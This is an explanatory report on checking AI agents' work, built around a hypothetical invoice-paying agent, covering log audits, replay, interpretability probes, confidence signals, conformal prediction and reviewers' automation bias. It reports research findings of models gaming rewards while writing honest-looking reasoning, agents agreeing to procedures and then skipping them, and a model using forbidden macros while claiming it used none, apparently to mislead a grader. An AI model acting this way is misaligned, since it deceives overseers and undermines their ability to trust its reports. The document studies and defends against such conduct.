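Even when the reward does not depend on a model's reasoning, that reasoning may not stay faithful. In the 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, training that rewarded only the outcome taught models to exploit planted hints, but Young notes that the models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes another cause, a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. In the runs that included this penalty, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Perhaps the original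 models rarely wrote about cheating, so ordinary-looking reasoning was the easiest way to keep the penalty low.

A company that fine-tunes its own invoice agent should therefore base penalties on the agent's payments, not on its reasoning text. To tell whether the agent is cheating less or just mentioning it less, the company also needs a measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as a program that detects when the agent uses planted shortcuts.

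### What agents say they did

When an agent misreports what it did, the error is easier to expose than when it misreports why, because the log records its actions. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared six models' promises with their tool calls. In the main experiment, an agent had to open and check 50 files one at a time, though it also had a tool that could process them in a batch.

Under the default wording, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions, though they agreed to it more than 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions and used the batch-reading shortcut every time. Compliance depended heavily on the wording. When the instructions explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of cases, while Llama 3.3 complied in 10% and GPT-4o never did. A single correction during the session fixed the behaviour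 in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it, and removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 75%.

Compliance also varied with the procedure. Agents told to record a rationale for each decision did so in 97% of sessions, but agents told to find and mask personal data before analysing a file did so in only 4%, even though they had no batch tool that might have led them to skip the step. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards detailed, helpful text regardless of the order in which an agent works. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may comply more often.

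Shin also uses a theorem from information theory to argue that nobody can reliably detect the gap from an agent's text alone. The theorem shows only that an observer can't extract more information about the agent's actions than the text contains, and experiments are needed to find out how much that is. Nine people who read only the agents' text failed, as a group, to recognise any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. A reader who assumed that every agent had cheated would get the same score, so this doesn't show that people miss violations. Six language models classified 40% to 53% of sessions correctly on average, somewhat better than the 33% expected from guessing. A program that read the logs got at least 95% right.

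If the invoice agent reports that it compared 200 invoices with their goods receipts, one line of code can check that the log contains 200 calls that opened the right receipts. A runtime monitor can also block payment of any invoice until the agent has opened its receipt. Neither the log check nor the monitor can show that the agent used what it read, because an agent that opens a receipt and ignores it leaves the same log as one that checks every line.

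### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run fails, the last bad action is easy to find in the log, but the cause often lies much earlier. Auditors usually look for the first step where a correct action would have made the run succeed. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, measures how well language models find that step. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

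The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases. The best result for identifying the exact step was 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. The difficulty that Du and colleagues found suggests that scores were low because a step's wording reveals little about how much it mattered.

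An auditor can find the step more reliably by replaying the run. The agent finishes the task many times from a saved copy of the state after each step, and the auditor counts how often it succeeds. Suppose the invoice agent has paid for rejected goods. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Starting point | Successful replays out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Before the first step | 45 |
| After reading the invoice | 45 |
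| After reading the purchase order | 44 |
| After reading the goods receipt but not the correction to it | 8 |
| After writing that all three documents match | 2 |
| After paying | 0 |

The chance of success falls sharply three steps into the run, when the agent skips the correction. The later statement that the documents match is false, but by then the payment was already likely to be wrong.

Replaying a 100-step run 50 times from every step would take 5,000 replays. If the chance of success falls only once, the auditor can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes about seven starting points and 350 replays. The replays must run on a copy of the accounting system, so that no real money moves, and the copy must contain the same data as on the day of the failure. Chance alone can shift the number of successes in 50 replays by up to seven in either direction, so small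 drops aren't reliable evidence of a real change.

This method finds slips, errors the agent usually avoids. If the agent always overlooks corrections, every replay fails from the start and no step stands out. The auditor then has to repair a suspected step by hand, for example by showing the agent the correction, and see whether the run succeeds. The log has no entry for a document the agent never opened, so to find that step the auditor has to compare the log with a list of what the job required.

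## Reading the model's internal computation

Whoever runs a model can record every number in the computation behind its reasoning and tool calls, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. Customers of commercial models usually cannot see these numbers, so most research on interpreting them uses open models or comes from the developers.

### From activations to attribution graphs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Within a layer, an attention component moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP then processes each token separately.

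Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activity that each represent one concept, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 5". They can find features with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder has many more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at once. This restriction makes each unit more likely to represent a single concept. Researchers label the units by looking at the texts that activate them most.

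*Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders to create a replacement model. An attribution graph maps one computation in the replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how strongly each feature influenced the others and the output.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

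Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, so each graph also contains error nodes that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain the attention patterns.

### How a model added 36 and 59

The same study traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the exact last digit of the sum, 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

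When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, its reply described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a different process.

The explanation is correct arithmetic, so a reader can use it to check the sum, but it would mislead them about the cause of a mistake. If the model had answered 85, the last digit would be right, so the fault would more likely be in the approximate route. A reader who relied on the explanation would instead suspect a forgotten carry.

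The addition features were also active in text that contained no sums. In a list of academic citations, the model predicted a journal's publication year by adding the volume number to the founding year. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. An invoice agent may well use the same features when it fills in a column of totals.

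### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Drawing and interpreting one graph takes skilled work, so it can't be done by hand for every step an agent takes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, automated the check. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Train a transcoder for every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B and put it in the MLP's place. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token.
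2. Build an attribution graph for each reasoning step the model writes.
3. Prune the graph to the parts that carry most of the influence, and reduce it to a list of measurements, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they are connected.
4. Give these measurements to a classifier trained on steps already labelled right or wrong, which estimates whether the new step is wrong.

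The researchers compared CRV with ten other methods, which used either the model's output probabilities or its activations. The table gives the AUROC (how well a score ranks wrong steps above correct ones) and the share of correct steps a method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best alternative | Correct steps flagged, CRV | Correct steps flagged, best alternative |
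|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 79.6% | 86.3% |

CRV beat every alternative on every task, but on word problems it is far from usable as an alarm. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flags about four in five of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 steps, 66 are wrong, and CRV catches 63 of them but raises 743 false alarms. Some of these false alarms may be wrong steps mislabelled as correct, because another language model labelled the word-problem steps. On a sample of the logic and arithmetic problems, that model's labels matched people's on 84% of steps.

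The classifier also transfers poorly between kinds of work. It scored 0.570 on word problems when trained on arithmetic alone, below the best alternative, and 0.444 when trained on logic, worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds raised its score to 0.706. A company would therefore need a large set of labelled errors from its own invoices.

This method would also need a lot of computing power. Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 10 billion tokens of text with 32 Nvidia H200 processors, for a model much smaller than those behind leading agents. They say the method takes too much computing power for everyday checking and present it as a scientific instrument. Newer techniques trace circuits through a model's own neurons, without training transcoders.

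CRV lets an engineer trace a flagged step back to particular features, which a simple alarm does not. In one problem, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7, and got 105. The graph showed unusually strong activity in a feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They repaired another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. The researchers chose these two examples, and the study does not report how often such repairs succeed.

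### Probes for invented facts

A probe takes much less computation. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The model has already computed the activation, so the probe adds almost no computation and can run on every token.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. A language model with web search labelled the training data. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90. Methods based on the model's uncertainty reached 0.71.

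The better probe caught 72% of invented items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones. In a court filing with 200 names, dates and citations, ten of them invented, it would catch about seven and wrongly flag 19. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for high-stakes use. When they had the model decline to answer whenever the probe flagged something, meaningfully reducing invented answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones. The probe targets invented items, so it can also miss a real case cited for the wrong point.

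A probe trained on one model worked almost as well on text written by another. A customer of a closed model could therefore check its output for invented text by running it through an open model that has a probe. The probe would detect text that produces activations in the open model like those produced by invented text. It couldn't detect why the closed model made a mistake, because it can't read that model's activations.

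*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for probes. It covers seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected invented facts better than probes did. Obeso and colleagues' results partly agree. On short trivia questions, an uncertainty measure slightly outperformed the simple probe for Llama 3.1 8B (0.94 against 0.92), but the probe was well ahead for the 70-billion-parameter model (0.95 against 0.84). Probes therefore seem most useful on large models and long answers.

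Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by pushing activations in the direction the probe had learned, but this failed in all seven models. A probe can detect a sign of an error without locating its cause.

Invoice agents more often need to avoid contradicting a document they have been given. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained probes to detect such contradictions. A probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.98 out of 1 on news summaries but only 0.70 on stories with planted contradictions, where a probe on the larger 27B version scored 0.84. The news summaries may have contained surface clues that made the contradictions easier to detect.

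### Probes on agents

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, applied probes to wrong tool calls. They tested 18 models on 750 requests each and excluded from the probe analysis any model that got 20% or more wrong. Ordinary code can easily catch some errors, such as text where a number belongs. For an agent that pays invoices, a probe could help catch plausible but wrong values that code can't easily detect, such as $980 instead of $890.

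Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. But to catch 90% of the wrong calls, they had to flag about 34% of the correct ones in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. If a large model gets 100 of 1,000 calls wrong, the probe catches 90 of them and also flags about 306 correct calls. Probes trained to detect wrong values on one set of requests had an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.75 on another. The test used single calls with clear instructions, so long runs could be harder.

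Other researchers use probes to predict early in a run whether it will fail. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round for a small agent on a crafting game. For another agent on a simulated shopping site, the AUROC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

Such scores may mostly reflect which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate, without looking at the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task, it is no better than guessing because all ten runs get the same score.

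Across large collections of runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945. When the researchers compared successes and failures of the same agent on the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55, and probes were weak too. Monitors would have needed to score about 0.84 to 0.93 for stopping runs early to save resources. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents. A company can use an early probe to decide which invoices to give to a clerk, but it has little reason to trust one to identify which attempt at an invoice is going wrong.

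### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researchers insert the activations at placeholder tokens in the question. Training requires questions with known answers, such as which words came before or after the text that produced the activations.

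A natural language autoencoder doesn't need such answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In three Claude models, the descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

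Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to solve a sum with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure, and an attribution graph supported this account. The model was right in this test, but an invoice agent that ignored a ledger lookup in the same way could pay a bill twice.

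In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of code shortcut, in a task that forbade macros. It also added a line to its program stating that it had used none. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a system that measures how strongly each layer leans towards certain words as the model reasons, then compares the pattern with those of faithful and unfaithful examples. VERITAS averaged 0.74 to 0.75 in balanced accuracy, which means roughly one verdict in four is wrong. The best alternatives scored about 0.65, and guessing scores 0.5.

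### Detecting invented descriptions

The verbaliser is a language model and also makes things up. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split the output of four released autoencoders into claims and compared them with the text the model had been processing. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. For example, when a text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

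The same descriptions also contained plenty of real information, because another model using them alone picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Both findings follow from the training, which rewards any wording that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not it is true. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, invented details became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente's group had found a roughly constant rate.

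Checking a description against the text can't settle its claims about the model's plans or beliefs, which auditors most want to know. For example, if a description says the model expects a grader but the text doesn't mention one, the claim counts as unsupported even though it may be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that a description can reflect the verbaliser's own processing instead of the monitored model's.

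Auditors therefore use several indirect checks:

- Repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, as were claims about general themes compared with specific details.
- Deletion. Removing a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to judge single claims.
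- Intervention. The researchers edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edit into a change in the activation, and got the model to change its rhyme about half the time.
- Listed answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence. Scoring each possible answer from a list separated right from wrong answers best.

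To find out why an agent paid an invoice, an auditor could use the last method and have an oracle score three possible reasons: "the documents matched", "the supplier was familiar" and "a note claimed approval". This works only if the real reason is on the list.

Better training may also reduce made-up claims. Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that a description must also help remove noise from the activation. This kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes another training method, meant to reduce both the details that descriptions lose and the plausible ones they invent.

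### Models built to be understood

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on explanations added to a model afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she pointed out that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if it always matched the model, the model would be unnecessary. Her main example was COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts used to predict reoffending. A few published rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate.

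Rudin's claim that understandable models need not be less accurate was mainly about data with meaningful columns, such as ages and amounts. Nobody has written a short set of rules for interpreting a supplier's email. But once a model has extracted the amounts and quantities from an invoice, the decision to pay depends on the kind of data Rudin meant, and a company can use fixed rules to make it.

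Researchers have since tried to build language models that are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the connections between units are zero. To close a quotation in computer code, one model detected the opening quotation mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied that type to the end. The circuits for such tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models of equal ability. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to match ordinary ones, and the researchers had not managed to make larger models as easy to understand.

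A concept-based model has a layer whose units stand for named concepts, and its predictions pass through that layer. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, 2025), such a model matched ordinary models at classifying text. To write fluent text, it also needed units without names, so the named concepts didn't account for everything it wrote. In February 2026, Guide Labs released a larger concept-based model, Steerling-8B, which the company says has about 90% of the capability of existing models. Even a complete list of named concepts wouldn't guarantee a good decision, but it would let an auditor notice if a model gave "familiar supplier" far too much weight.

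### How a known mechanism shortens a proof

Understanding a mechanism can also help prove how accurate a model is. Jason Gross and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using tiny models that pick the largest number in a short list. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, which means 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists when each has four numbers from 0 to 63.

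A shorter proof relies on how the model works. The model gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. For each possible largest number, the proof can therefore establish how much attention the smaller numbers could draw away in the worst case, and whether the model would still output the largest one. This requires checking only 4,096 pairs or 262,144 triples of numbers instead of whole lists. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a higher guaranteed accuracy.

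*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the approach to small networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. The proof ran three times as fast as checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, the explanation was too incomplete to support that guarantee.

Those incomplete parts are the main reason the method has been limited to small models. Every explanation leaves out some small, patternless effects, and a proof has to assume that they all shift the model's score in the wrong direction. If 1,000 leftover effects each change a score by 0.01 in a random direction, they typically add up to about 0.3, but the proof must allow for 10. Each further layer can magnify this overestimate until the guarantee is useless. Most tasks a large model performs also lack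 a formal definition of a correct answer.

### The dispute over mechanistic understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for understanding models in detail in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's faults before release, and hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most of them. As of December 2026, published tools are still far from doing this.

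In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott of the Center for AI Safety argue that large models are complex systems, like weather or brains, and that no account short enough for a person to grasp could capture one. They favour studying and controlling broad patterns of activity instead of individual parts.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these. His team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, close relatives of transcoders, in March 2025 after simple probes detected harmful requests better. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues gave up complete reverse engineering as their main aim and proposed judging methods by their results on practical problems. Leo Gao defended the original aim the same month in *An Ambitious Vision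 for Interpretability*. He argued that a fix based on a known cause is more likely to hold in new conditions, and cited his sparse models as evidence of steady progress.

The evidence on detecting errors mostly favours Nanda. CRV beat the probes in its own tests, but it takes too much computation for routine use, and explaining a mechanism doesn't help a company that needs an alarm within a second. Gao's argument is stronger for repairs. Roy and colleagues corrected no errors by following a probe in seven models, while Zhao and colleagues corrected two errors after tracing each to a single feature. However, two corrected errors can't fairly be compared with failures in seven models.

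Gao could also cite the predictors that seemed to detect failing runs but had mostly learned which tasks were hard. Understanding what the predictors relied on would have revealed this problem, which was not apparent from their high scores. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found it by comparing repeated runs of the same task, without tracing any mechanism.

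## Handing doubtful cases to a person

Probes and circuit tracing still miss too many errors and raise too many false alarms to be used alone to decide which payments go through. A company can instead let its agent handle the invoices it is likely to get right and send the rest to a clerk. This requires a measure of doubt that picks out the risky invoices and a clerk who can recognise an error and stop it. If 80% of the agent's errors reach the clerk and the clerk catches half of those, the handover stops only 40% of the agent's errors.

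### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs $20, a wrong payment costs $2,000, and the clerk catches every error. If the agent has a probability p of being wrong about an invoice, paying it without review has an expected cost of p × $2,000. A review always costs $20. The two costs are equal when p is 20/2,000, or 1%, so the agent should act alone only when its chance of error is below 1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

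| Cost of an error | Agent may act alone if its chance of error is below |
|---|---|
| $50 | 40% |
| $2,000 | 1% |
| $20,000 | 0.1% |
| $200,000 | 0.01% |

Few companies can run enough tests to show an error rate below 0.01%, so most should have a person review their largest payments however confident the agent is. Applying the rule also requires putting a monetary value on an error, which is hard to do for a wrong drug dose.

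To apply the threshold, the company needs the chance of error for each invoice, not just the average. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a month and gets 50 wrong. If it states 95% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but every invoice is over the 1% threshold and the clerk has to review them all. A second agent with the same error rate might be able to identify 100 invoices on which its chance of error is 45.5%, and have a 0.5% chance of error on each of the other 900.

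| Policy | Reviews | Wrong payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 50 | $100,000 |
| Review every invoice | 1,000 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Review the 100 doubtful invoices | 100 | 4.5 | $11,000 |

The saving comes from discrimination, because the second agent can tell which invoices are risky. Calibration also matters. If the second agent stated 99.5% confidence on the doubtful invoices and 99.9% on the others, its ranking would be just as good, but no invoice would cross the threshold and the company would lose $100,000. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. The company could use past results to learn how often the agent is right when it states 99.5% confidence, but no adjustment can separate risky invoices from safe ones if the agent's original confidence didn't.

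### How well agents know their limits

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, or after seeing the finished code. It could read files but not run tests. The table gives the AUROC of these estimates, which is 0.5 for guessing.

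| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before the task | AUROC afterwards | AUROC afterwards, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made before the task distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, although the estimating agent had less information. The difference is not statistically significant for any one model, but it has the same direction in all three. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the agent reviewing it.

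Claude's confidence during the work was no better as a signal. It averaged 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was right, reduced overconfidence but roughly doubled the cost. In one ordinary review, the agent gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. When asked to look for bugs, it found that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. For GPT, though, the new instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad code. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates cut its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting reviews, but rescaling doesn't improve the estimates' weak ranking of good code above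 bad.

These models date from around the end of 2025. Agents aren't always overconfident, and those that Nadgir and colleagues tested were far too pessimistic about their chances of success. In both studies, though, confidence was a poor guide to which runs had failed.

### Better signals of doubt

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate an agent's chance of success from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words throughout the run, not from what the agent says about itself. They reduce these probabilities to 48 measurements, such as how uncertain the first step was and how confidence changed from step to step. A linear model, fitted to past runs with known results, converts the measurements into the estimate.

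On graduate-level science questions, this method cut the calibration error from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. A company with such a signal would learn that its agent often fails on hard cases, but little about which cases it fails. The method also requires the word probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

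Developers can also train an agent to state its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model estimate at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed, and used the Brier score of that estimate as a reward. On average, this reward is highest when the model states its true chance of success. In two text-based game environments and a simulated shop, the estimates' AUROC, which measures how well they separate successful runs from failed ones, rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

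Part of that gain has little to do with the model's ability to assess itself. A predictor given only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained model's confidence in two of the three environments. With the effects of both removed, the trained model's confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81, well above the untrained model's. In live runs in one game, training also reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate.

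Like the early probes, the trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, which is enough to decide which invoices go to the clerk. Both were much worse at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

The easiest signal of doubt to get is a model declining to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the factual questions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to measure this. The set originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

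Leading models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, the firm's article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable answered about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of the questions it didn't get right. A low rate of wrong answers doesn't prove that a model is good either, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate,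 at 8%.

The test covers recalled facts, while a payment agent's doubtful cases mostly concern the documents it is given. A model that guesses at facts may still flag a missing goods receipt, so a company has to test for this separately.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a score of doubt into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose the payment agent can pay, hold or reject an invoice, and scores each option by how implausible it is. The company takes 999 past invoices with known correct decisions, sorts the scores the agent gave those decisions from lowest to highest, and uses the 990th as a cutoff.

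For a new invoice, the agent keeps every option that scores at or below the cutoff. If exactly one option is left, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, it hands the invoice to the clerk.

If the new invoice is the same kind of case as the 999 old ones, the score of its correct decision is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 99% chance of being within the first 990, in which case the agent keeps the correct option. This guarantee holds however bad the model is. If the model's scores were uninformative, the agent would keep several options for most invoices and hand nearly every invoice to a person.

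Old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A model update breaks this condition, and so does a new type of supplier or a fraudster who studies which invoices get through.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the miss rate across all invoices, not the rate among those the agent handles alone. If the agent acts alone on half the invoices and all the misses fall in that half, 2% of its unsupervised decisions are wrong, twice the threshold in the payment example. The 99% is also an average over all the sets of past invoices the company might have drawn. With any one set of 999, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.

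The company can directly measure the error rate among invoices the agent decides alone. It fixes the cutoff, collects 300 new invoices that the agent would have decided alone, and has someone check them all. If that person finds no errors, then by the rule of three the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

### What reviewers catch

The 1% threshold assumed a clerk who catches every error. In experiments with planted errors, reviewers often catch far fewer. The cause is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

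*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test with a coding agent. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which the agent asked permission for each command. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have raised that only to 89.6%, because the testers caught six commands that the classifier missed.

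Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, so programmers may be more careful in practice. But in records from real use, people approve 97% of permission requests, which also suggests that they pay little attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

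Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than others, perhaps because they used agents more heavily.

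There is more evidence on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none, because the comparison group had correct advice.

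A study of heart sounds suggests that bad advice from an AI can make people less accurate than they would be alone. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then lowered its actual accuracy in four stages from 90% to zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them also judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and those first judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, so the drop came from the AI's bad advice. Only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

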